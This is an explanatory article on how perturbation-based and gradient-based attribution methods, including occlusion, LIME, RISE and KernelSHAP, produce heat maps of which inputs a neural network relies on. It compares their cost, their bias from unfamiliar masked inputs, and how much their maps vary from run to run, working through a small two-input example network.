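# Forward and backward methods for finding which inputs a neural network relies on: how they work, what they cost and how random they are

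## What is input attention, and what are the two ways of computing it?

Input attention measures how much each part of an input contributed to a chosen output of a neural network. For an image classifier the parts are usually pixels or patches of pixels, and for a language model they are words or pieces of words. The score for each part together make up a heat map, which people usually draw as colours over the image or text. There are two ways to compute the scores. Forward methods change the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Backward methods run the network once and then pass a quantity back from the output to the input, layer by layer.

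### Networks, forward passes and backward passes

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels a colour picture as a cat or a dog. If the picture is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and each pixel needs three numbers for red, green and blue, the classifier maps 30,000 numbers to a label. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Heat maps are computed after training, with the parameters fixed.

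The function consists of layers of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) defines as f(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. Most of the difficulty in computing heat maps comes from the non-linear function, because without it a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input's contribution would be its weight times its value.

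The final layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) describes how the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A logit concerns only its own class, but a class's probability can fall either because its own logit fell or because another class's logit rose. The person making a heat map must choose one number to explain, called the target score, and often chooses the logit of a single class.

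A network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 + h2

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, h1 and h2 are the two neurons of the middle layer, and y is the target score. There are no biases. A forward pass is one run from input to output. For the input (3, 1), the first neuron's sum is 3 + 1 = 4 and the second's is 3 − 1 = 2. Both sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, giving h1 = 4 and h2 = 2. The output is y = 2·4 + 2 = 10. If x2 were larger than x1, the second sum would be negative and h2 would be zero.

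The gradient of the target score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient for a pixel is 5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.05. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all the inputs using the chain rule. If a neuron changes three times as fast as an input, and the score changes twice as fast as the neuron, then the score changes six times as fast as the input along that route. If several routes connect an input to the score, the backward pass adds their rates.

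*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the forward pass computes and stores a value at every node, and the backward pass needs those values to work out the local rates. For example, a ReLU's rate is 1 if its sum was positive and 0 if its sum was negative, so the backward pass needs the sum from the forward pass. Training uses the backward pass to get gradients for the parameters, and a backward method continues the same pass to the input. Some backward methods replace the gradient with relevance, a share of the target score, and use their own rules for dividing it.

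The same textbook distinguishes the reverse mode of automatic differentiation just described from a "forward mode", which also computes gradients but starts from the inputs. Forward mode is not a forward method in the sense used here, because it does not replace part of the input and rerun the network.

### What a heat map means

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* represents a heat map for class c as a list of relevance scores, one for each input feature. It lists several names for such maps, including sensitivity map, saliency map, pixel attribution map and feature relevance. Each map is computed for one input and one output, and it covers only the input. Finding which training examples shaped the answer is a separate task called data attribution, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out. A map can be computed even when the answer is wrong. In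 one of Molnar's examples, the image classifier VGG-16 labelled a photograph of an octopus "eel" with 70% probability, and the maps for that picture concern the evidence for "eel".

"Contributed" is ambiguous, though. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) separates sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes, from saliency, which is how much an input actually affected the prediction. Suppose a score equals 5 times x, and x is 0. The score is highly sensitive to x, but x added nothing to it. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Measuring a contribution requires comparing the input with a reference that lacks the part in question. For images, the reference is often a uniformly grey picture. Molnar warns that the choice of reference strongly affects the map.

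For the small network above, a heat map is just two numbers. Even these are not obvious, because both inputs feed both neurons and there is more than one defensible way to divide the 10 between the inputs.

There is also no list of correct answers to check a map against. Molnar ran three backward methods on a photograph of a dog beside a book, which VGG-16 had labelled "greyhound" with 35% probability. Two highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while the third, Grad-CAM, highlighted only the book. Grad-CAM may have been wrong, but we can't tell from the picture alone, because the network may have depended on something that a person would ignore.

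### Attention weights are a different quantity

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain numbers that go by the name of attention. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In an attention layer, each position gathers information from other positions by taking a weighted average of their vectors, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. In the notation of Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, the weight on token t is

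α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

where q is a vector for the position that gathers, k_t is a vector for token t, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. The weights are positive, they add up to 1, and they come free with the forward pass. So people draw them over the text as though they were a heat map.

The word "attention" also causes confusion because it doesn't always refer to attention layers. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) uses "attention heat map" for a map of input attention, meaning pixel contributions, in image classifiers such as VGG19, which has no attention layers.

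Bastings and Filippova give the main reason the two differ. An attention weight describes one point in the middle of the computation, and by then the vector at a given position may already hold information from other words. So a large weight on the seventh position doesn't necessarily mean that the seventh word mattered.

Jain and Wallace ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They used recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained for text classification, question answering and inference. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by leave-one-out, which is the change in output when one word is removed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across their datasets, attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients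 and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the recurrent part with a simpler one that does not mix neighbouring words, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, as one would expect if mixing causes the low agreement.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. For one negative film review, they replaced the original weights, which were concentrated on the word "waste", with a very different set concentrated on "was". The network's output stayed at 0.01.

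Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to this second experiment. They argued that the weights are the product of trained parameters, so replacing them separately for each text disconnects them from the model that produced them. They also found that forcing all the weights to be equal barely hurt accuracy on some of the datasets, which made those datasets of little use for testing attention. And when they used trained attention weights to guide a much simpler classifier, it did better than with equal weights. On hospital records for diabetes, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.404 to 0.753. So the weights carry information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, and those are the results relevant to input attention.

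Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found similar evidence in larger models, using four language models of seven to eight billion parameters. They scored each token's importance with four measures, deleted the top-scoring or bottom-scoring tokens' vectors from the attention layers, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide of the four. The first token in a text often receives a lot of attention but adds very little to the layer's output, because the output also depends on the length and direction of the vectors being averaged. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the explanatory value of attention weights as contested. That dispute is partly about what counts as an explanation, but attention weights are at best a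 rough measure of how much each input contributed.

### Where the forward and backward split comes from

An early paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), uses both a forward and a backward method. The forward method tests whether an image classifier locates the object in a picture or merely uses its surroundings. It slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and when the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". The backward method, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, runs the layers in reverse to project a chosen neuron's activity back onto the pixels.

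Zeiler and Fergus then used the square to check the deconvnet. When the square covered the region that the projection had picked out, the activity of the corresponding neurons fell, as it should if the projection was right. In their picture of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer came from text on the car, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. These results are compatible because the first concerns some neurons in the middle of the network and the second concerns the final output. Two maps are therefore comparable only if they share a target score.

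A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and showed how closely this method resembles the deconvnet.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced the word "forward" in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They sorted earlier work into "perturbation-based forward propagation approaches" and "backpropagation-based approaches", and put their own method in the second group. They criticized forward methods mostly for the computation they require, since every change to the input needs its own forward pass, while a backward method needs a single backward pass. They added that changing one input at a time can miss inputs that can substitute for each other, but they did not mention randomness.

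In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) distinguished "input modification" from "back propagation-based" methods, with a third category for maps built from a late layer of the network. Under input modification they listed perturbed inputs, masks and noise. They objected that such methods can require a lot of computation and need exhaustive changes, which would not be random.

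Chen and colleagues use the plainest names for the two approaches, forward visualization and backward visualization. They used Iwana and colleagues' method to produce heat maps to help them craft images that mislead many classifiers at once. They again list noise, masking and perturbation as ways to change the input, but add that forward methods "consume much time and may introduce randomness".

The two-way split has stayed in use longer than any of these labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still groups gradient and backpropagation methods in one family and perturbation and occlusion methods in another. It also notes, as the older papers do not, that a forward method only requires submitting inputs and collecting outputs, while a backward method requires a differentiable network and access to its internals.

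Chen and colleagues gave no measurement of the randomness and cited no source for it, which is normal for one sentence in a survey of related work. Their examples support it unevenly. Noise involves chance, but for masking they cite Zeiler and Fergus, who moved their square systematically, so a second run on the same image would give the same map. They cite the same paper again under backward visualization. For perturbation they cite a genetics paper that, as Shrikumar and colleagues describe it, introduced mutations at individual positions in a DNA sequence, which doesn't require a random draw either.

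The claim to test is that forward methods are slow and may be random, while backward methods are neither. We can check speed by counting passes through the network. Randomness is harder to check because "may" leaves open whether changing the input always involves chance or does so only when there are too many possible changes to try them all.

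## How do forward methods find what matters by changing the input?

An ideal forward method would remove every combination of an input's parts and measure which removal changes the output most. This is infeasible because there are too many combinations, as Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021) explain in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*. A mask lists which parts to keep and which to remove. Each part has two options, so 20 parts already allow 2^20 masks, about a million. Practical forward methods therefore test a small selection of changes. RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP draw the selection at random, while other methods follow a fixed rule or search for the change with the largest effect.

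### Removing one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus slide a grey square across the image according to a fixed rule. Their map shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, so low values mark the areas the classifier relied on. The same runs can also produce maps of other quantities, such as the most probable label or the activity of a group of neurons.

Leave-one-out applies the same idea to any list of parts. If f is the target score, the score for part i is

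score_i = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced by the fill value)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used it on the words of film reviews. They erased one word, recorded the probability P that the network gave to the correct sentiment label, and scored the word by the relative increase in −log P:

importance = (log P_with − log P_without) / (−log P_with)

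The formula printed by Li and colleagues has the opposite sign, but it could never give a score above 1, and their highest scores are far above 1. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" scored 104 and "dreadful" scored 44. Scores can get this large because the denominator is close to zero when the network is confident. Some scores were negative, which means the network did better without the word. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in a strongly positive review that mentioned "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Li and colleagues used the negative scores to find phrasings that caused the network to make mistakes.

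The example network gives y = 10 for the input (3, 1). With a fill value of zero, leave-one-out works as follows:

- Removing x1 gives the input (0, 1). Then h1 = 1 and h2 = ReLU(−1) = 0, so y = 2, a drop of 8.
- Removing x2 gives the input (3, 0). Then h1 = 3 and h2 = 3, so y = 9, a drop of 1.

The scores sum to 9, although removing both inputs lowers y by 10. The missing unit comes from the ReLU in h2. When x1 is present, x2 adds 2 to y through h1 and takes away 1 through h2, for a net effect of 1. When x1 is absent, h2 is already zero and can't fall further, so x2 adds the full 2. This dependence of x2's effect on x1 is called an interaction. Leave-one-out misses it because it measures each input's effect only while the other input is present. Removing the inputs one after the other accounts for all 10 units, but how they are divided between the inputs depends on the order. Removing x1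 first lowers y by 8 and then 2, while removing x2 first lowers it by 1 and then 9.

These results involve no chance, because the network, the input, the fill value and the list of removals determine every number. A second run gives 8 and 1 again. Repeating a run with the sliding grey square also gives the same map, unless its size or step length changes. Leave-one-out doesn't need to sample because there is only one removal to test for each part.

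### Replacing parts with noise or other letters

To find which region of an image a given neuron responds to, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered parts of images with random patches instead of grey ones. They took the images that activated the neuron most and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random 11-by-11-pixel patch at a different place in each copy. They used the changes in the neuron's activation to make a map for each image, then shifted the maps to centre the neuron's strongest response and averaged them. For neurons in a late layer of a network trained to recognise places, the regions were about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's connections would allow 195.

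The noise patches lay on a regular grid, three pixels apart, so only their content was random. Using the same patch every time would have made the whole procedure repeatable.

Networks that read DNA allow a more complete test because DNA has only four letters, which leaves three alternatives at each position. In saturation mutagenesis, researchers try every alternative at every position and record how the prediction changes. *Deep learning approaches for non-coding genetic variant effect prediction* counts this among the most important ways to interpret networks that predict the effects of genetic variants. One such network, DeepSEA, predicts among other things whether certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. The score for a substitution is the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A heat map shows the scores, with a column for each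 position and a row for each letter.

*DeepFun*, which describes a similar network, contains such a map for the 200 positions around a variant associated with ulcerative colitis. The target score is the predicted binding of the protein NFE2. As expected, changes in and around the protein's known binding pattern, TGACTCAGCA, lowered the prediction, but changing the variant from A to G raised it.

A sequence of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 possible single substitutions, so a computer can test them all and saturation mutagenesis needs no sampling. Like leave-one-out, it misses interactions between positions because it changes one position at a time. Testing every pair of substitutions would take about 4.5 million runs.

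### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to forward methods is that changing an input can make it unlike the data the network was trained on. A photograph with a grey square on it is unlike the photographs in most training sets, so the network may respond to the square itself. The drop in the target score then reflects the fill value more than the part of the photograph it replaced. This is less of a problem for DNA, because a mutated DNA sequence is still a DNA sequence.

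Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that had nothing to do with the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A forward method that relied on this run would treat the irrelevant patches as evidence for the tumour.

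This distortion is known as missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by how far masking shifts the mix of predicted classes:

bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of the original inputs that the network puts in class c, and q_c is the share after random masking. If a network with two classes classifies 50% of scans as healthy before masking and 80% after it, the bias is about 0.19. Some shift is legitimate, because a scan with its tumour covered should look healthy. But the shift towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels caused a similar skew towards unrelated classes, which made the maps from LIME indistinguishable from random ones.

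The fill value matters even in the example network, where no input is unfamiliar. With a fill value of 1 instead of 0, removing x1 gives (1, 1) and y = 4, a drop of 6. Removing x2 doesn't change y, because x2 already equals 1. The map changes from (8, 1) to (6, 0).

How serious the objection is depends on what the map is for. A network's response to an artefact such as a grey square is part of its behaviour, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017) accept in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. But they want to describe how a network behaves in normal use, which requires more natural replacements.

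### Averaging over plausible replacements

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three meanings of an "absent" input. A method can set the input to a fixed reference value, average over the values it takes in the data while ignoring the other inputs (the marginal approach), or average over the values that are likely given the remaining inputs (the conditional approach). The last two agree only when the inputs are independent, so they differ for images, where neighbouring pixels are dependent.

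Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tried both kinds of averaging in a method called prediction difference analysis. In the conditional version, the probability of class c without part i is an average over the values v that the part could take:

p(c | x without i) = Σ_v p(v | rest of x) · p(c | x with part i set to v)

The score is the resulting drop in log odds:

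score_i = log2 odds(c | x) − log2 odds(c | x without i)

A positive score means that the part was evidence for the class, and a negative score means that it was evidence against it.

They slid a 10-by-10-pixel window over the image. At each position they filled the window with 10 different samples, ran the classifier on each, averaged the probabilities and computed the score. The windows overlap, so a pixel's final score is the average score of all the windows that contained it. For the marginal version, they took the samples from the same place in other images. For the conditional version, they drew the samples from a normal distribution conditioned on a narrow border of surrounding pixels.

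Conditional sampling produced maps that concentrated more on the object, but it also changed what the maps measure. A pixel now scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and its neighbours do not predict it. If they do predict it, the sampler puts back nearly the same value, so the pixel can score low even when the classifier relies on it heavily.

The average in the formula is deterministic. For one letter of DNA it has four terms, so a computer could calculate it exactly. A colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels contains 300 numbers, each usually with 256 possible values, so the network can't be run on every possible patch, and Zintgraf and colleagues sampled patches instead. They saw no significant difference with more than 10 samples per window, but a single image still took 20 minutes on average with the classifier AlexNet and 70 minutes with VGG.

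They also tried windows of different sizes and were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect. The maps from larger windows were not averages of the single-pixel maps, which they would be if each pixel acted independently.

### Searching for the most effective mask

A sliding window tests only square regions. Another approach is to search for the mask itself, looking for a small region that destroys the prediction when removed or preserves it when kept. In a simple version of this, Zhou and colleagues divided each image into segments and repeatedly removed the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. When they used objects that people had outlined as the segments, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom images and the paintings in 81% of art gallery images. This search also involves no random draws.

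Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take any value m_i between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept) at each pixel. Writing x[m] for the masked image and f for the probability of the class, they look for the mask that minimises

f(x[m]) + λ · Σ_i (1 − m_i)

The first term favours masks that lower the probability. The second penalises masks that delete a lot of the image, and λ sets the balance. This is called the deletion game. The preservation game instead minimises λ · Σ_i m_i − f(x[m]) to find a small region that is enough for the prediction. Both searches start from a simple mask and improve it in about 300 steps, using the gradient of f with respect to the mask. The method is therefore a hybrid, because it uses backward passes to choose the change but measures the effect by running the altered image through the network.

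Searching makes the problem of unfamiliar inputs worse, because an image on which the network fails is exactly what the deletion game rewards. One of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. They found that a blurred fill was less prone to this than a constant colour or noise, which more easily create sharp edges. They also extended the objective to

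E_τ[f(x_τ[m])] + λ1 · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + λ2 · Σ_i |∇m_i|^β

where x_τ is the image shifted by a random distance of up to three pixels, E_τ is the average over those shifts, and the last term penalises abrupt changes in the mask. The shifts stop the mask from exploiting exact pixel positions. They also introduce chance into a search that would otherwise not need it.

The balance between the terms is hard to interpret, as the example network shows. Suppose the mask must either keep each input or set it to zero, and f is y. The simpler objective is 10 if nothing is deleted, 2 + λ if only x1 is deleted, 9 + λ if only x2 is deleted, and 2λ if both are deleted. Its minimum comes from deleting both if λ is below 2, only x1 if λ is between 2 and 8, and nothing if λ is above 8.

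Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoided this by fixing the size of the mask in advance. To keep a fraction a of n pixels, they look for the mask

m_a = argmax f(x[m]), over smooth masks with Σ_i m_i = a·n

In the example network, keeping one of the two inputs means keeping x1, which gives y = 9, and there is no λ to choose. They repeat the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image, and then pick the smallest area that brings the score up to a threshold f0, such as the score of the unaltered image:

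a* = min { a : f(x[m_a]) ≥ f0 }

To hold the mask's area at a fixed fraction a during the search, the method sorts the mask's n values and penalises their squared distance from a list of (1 − a)·n zeros followed by a·n ones. The penalty's weight is so large that its exact value hardly affects the mask. In one image, a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole, which implies that some of the rest counted against the class.

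Fong and colleagues' conclusion that no smaller mask would produce an equally high score is true only if the search has found the best mask of each size, which a step-by-step search cannot guarantee. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (Byra and Skibbe, 2025) adapted the technique by using a small network to compute the mask from pixel coordinates. When Byra and Skibbe started this network from different random weights, some images got plausible masks that did not overlap. An image can contain several regions that are each enough for the prediction, and a single mask may show only one of them.

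Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, trained a second network, called a latent attention network, to produce the masks. For each part of the input it outputs a number A between 0 and 1, which sets how much noise η to mix in:

x̃ = A·η + (1 − A)·x

Values of A near 0 mark the important parts. Training minimises the average, over draws of the noise, of

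L(F(x̃), F(x)) − β · mean(A)

where F is the network being explained, L measures how far its output moves, and β sets the reward for adding noise. The mask network thus learns how much noise each part tolerates. For images, the "noise" was another picture drawn from the training set, which keeps the altered input closer to real pictures.

In one experiment, the classifier had to recognise digits placed anywhere in an image. The maps showed a blob around the digit and a grid across the background that was the same for every image. Grimm and colleagues suspected that the classifier used the grid points to locate the digit. When they retrained it on images that never had a digit in the bottom right corner, the grid disappeared from that corner and the classifier did worse on digits placed there. Training a mask network involves many random draws, but the trained network always gives the same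 map for the same input.

### Generated fills and networks that tolerate gaps

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined the search for a mask with realistic fills. They used a generative network that completes a picture from the pixels that remain. Instead of a single mask, they learn a probability of keeping each pixel, and these probabilities form the heat map. To find a small region that supports the prediction, they minimise the average, over random masks and fills, of

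−s(x[m]) + λ · Σ_i m_i

where s is the log odds of the class. On 1,971 images, their best generator put a smaller share of the map outside the box around the object than grey, blurred or noisy fills did. This is weak evidence that the maps are more accurate, since a classifier may really use the background. The method takes about a minute per image and samples both masks and fills. It also adds a second network, whose errors can affect the map.

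Another solution is to explain a network that can process an image with parts missing. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each one as a token, so one can drop a patch instead of masking it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this substantially reduced the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified but vision transformers classified correctly when the masked tokens were dropped. Choosing a transformer is not enough by itself. The network in the brain-scan example was also a vision transformer, but Sridhar and colleagues set the patches to zero instead of dropping them.

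One can also retrain a network on masked inputs so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and outsiders can't do it if they can reach the model only through a company's interface. It also produces a different network, so the map may not describe the original.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs less computation. It leaves the network as it is and changes its logits from z to Wz + b. They fit W and b, six numbers when there are two classes, so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the original input. On brain scans, the correction improved the maps from LIME and SHAP, in that the top-ranked parts alone better preserved the original prediction. The correction can remove a general lean towards "healthy". But because it depends only on the logits, it cannot distinguish a scan whose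 tumour is covered from one with black patches elsewhere if both produce the same logits.

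## Why are many forward methods random, and how much do their maps vary?

Many forward methods are random because they measure the effects of removing parts of the input in combination, and there are usually too many combinations to test them all. Testing every combination of d parts takes 2^d forward passes. For an image divided into a 7-by-7 grid, that is 2^49, or about 560 trillion passes, which would take about 18,000 years at 1,000 passes a second.

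A method can instead draw a few thousand masks at random and estimate the answer from those. The map then depends on which masks were drawn. Sampling error is the difference between a map computed from a finite number of random draws and the map that infinitely many would give. For a simple average, the typical size of this error depends on the number of draws and how much the score varies from mask to mask, but not on how many masks exist, so sampling is useful when 2^d is enormous.

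### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's score as the average target score over all the masks that keep the pixel. They estimate it from N random masks:

S_i = (1 / (N · E[M_i])) · Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k,i

Here x ⊙ M_k is the image multiplied by the k-th mask, so removed pixels become zero. M_k,i is 1 if the mask keeps pixel i and 0 otherwise, and E[M_i] is the probability that a mask keeps pixel i. The target score f is the probability of a class.

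RISE makes each mask from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability 1/2. It uses a coarse grid because switching every pixel on or off independently would allow far too many masks, and such small changes can affect the classifier unpredictably. RISE smoothly enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image and cuts out an image-sized piece at a random offset. It then runs the network on the masked image and adds the mask to the total, weighted by the resulting score. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

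The example network's input (3, 1) has only four possible masks. If RISE keeps each input with probability 1/2, each mask has probability 1/4 and adds 2y to the total of every input it keeps.

| Inputs kept | y | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| x1 only | 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| x2 only | 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **average** | 5.25 | 9.5 | 6 | 3.5 |

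The expected scores are 9.5 and 6. Each is an average output rather than a share of a single output, so they do not add up to 10. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the RISE score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. An extra input with no effect on the network would score 5.25, the average output over all masks, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

The difference between the two scores has a mean of 3.5, but single masks scatter widely around it. Their standard deviation is

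√((0² + 18² + (−4)² + 0²)/4 − 3.5²) ≈ 8.5

The average over N masks has a standard error of 8.5/√N. If we trust the ranking of x1 above x2 once the gap of 3.5 exceeds two standard errors, we need (2 · 8.5 / 3.5)², or about 24 masks. The standard error is 0.85 with 100 masks and 0.085 with 10,000, so each extra decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many runs.

Running each of the four masks once would give exactly 9.5 and 6, so random sampling is a poor choice for a network this small. It makes sense for photographs only because they have too many possible masks to run them all.

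Some of the error also comes from RISE's formula, which divides by the expected number of masks that keep an input, N/2, instead of the actual number. Dividing by the actual number lowers the standard deviation of the difference to about 5.3, so about 10 masks are enough.

### LIME: fitting a linear model to masked copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For an image, LIME first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels. It draws a random number of patches to keep, picks that many at random and greys out the rest. For a text, it removes words. After running the network on each altered copy, it fits a linear model to the results:

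g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i · z_i

where z_i is 1 if the copy contains part i and 0 otherwise. The weights w_i are the heat map. LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ_k π(z_k) · (f(z_k) − g(z_k))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where f(z_k) is the target score for the k-th copy, D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it moves away. To keep the result readable, LIME usually reports only a few parts. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then refits the weights of those that remain.

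For the example network, fitting all four masks with equal influence gives weights of 8.5 and 1.5. Giving more influence to the copies closest to the original moves the weights towards the leave-one-out scores of 8 and 1. The proximity function therefore affects the weights even without sampling error.

Ribeiro and colleagues thought that this weighting made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". They did not report how much the maps varied between runs, and later measurements suggest that LIME is less robust than they thought.

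### KernelSHAP: estimating Shapley values

An input's effect on y depends on the order in which the inputs are removed or added. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages the effect over all orders. In the example network this gives 8.5 for x1, whose effect is 9 or 8, and 1.5 for x2, whose effect is 2 or 1. The general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

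where S runs over all sets of parts that do not contain i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the target score when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must together account for the whole output, a missing part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the network changes so that the part's effect grows or stays the same with every combination of other parts.

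They also found a way to get these values from LIME's regression. Their method, KernelSHAP, replaces the proximity function with

π(z) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where s is the number of parts that the mask keeps and C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one part or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression, fitted to all masks, returns the Shapley values.

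In the example, only two masks lie between empty and full. One keeps x1 and gives 9, and the other keeps x2 and gives 2. These add up to 11, but the two scores must add up to 10, so the regression subtracts 0.5 from each, giving scores of 8.5 and 1.5. The definition of the scores involves no randomness, but KernelSHAP introduces it when d is large by fitting the regression to a sample of masks, drawing each with a probability proportional to its weight. If a fraction q of the sampled masks keep x1, the example's scores become 8 + q and 2 − q. They can range from (8, 2) to (9, 1), with a standard error of 0.5/√N. This is far less than for RISE, partly because the scores must sum to 10.

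KernelSHAP often samples background examples as well as masks. It can fill in a missing part of the input with values from a set of these examples, rather than a constant, and average the results. If the set is a random sample of the data, the map changes with the sample even when the masks stay the same.

### How much maps change from run to run

To measure run-to-run variation, a researcher keeps the network, the input and all settings fixed and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines the consistency of LIME over R runs as the average agreement between all pairs of runs:

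consistency = (2 / (R(R − 1))) · Σ_{a<b} ρ(map_a, map_b)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the parts identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset. The model was a random forest of 500 decision trees, and each run used 1,000 altered copies and reported the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied. The lasso makes this worse, because a small change in the estimates can swap one feature for another. One case doesn't show how common the problem is, but several other studies describe the same behaviour. In *SAM* (2020), LIME's heat maps for images often changed with the seed and the number of samples. *Green LIME* (2025) warns that a variable can have a positive effect in one run and a negative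 effect in the next.

*BayLIME* (2020) notes that speeding up LIME makes its repeated runs less consistent. Running the network takes up most of LIME's time, so the only effective way to speed it up is to run the network on fewer copies of the input.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of KernelSHAP lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. A second run with the same network and applicant lists savings, the checking account and credit history.

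That case, from the German Credit dataset, is unusual, because across the dataset the leading feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. But on a larger credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times on each case, with 100 background examples and up to 1,024 masks. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so there are only 1,024 possible masks, and the differences should come from the choice of background examples rather than the masks.

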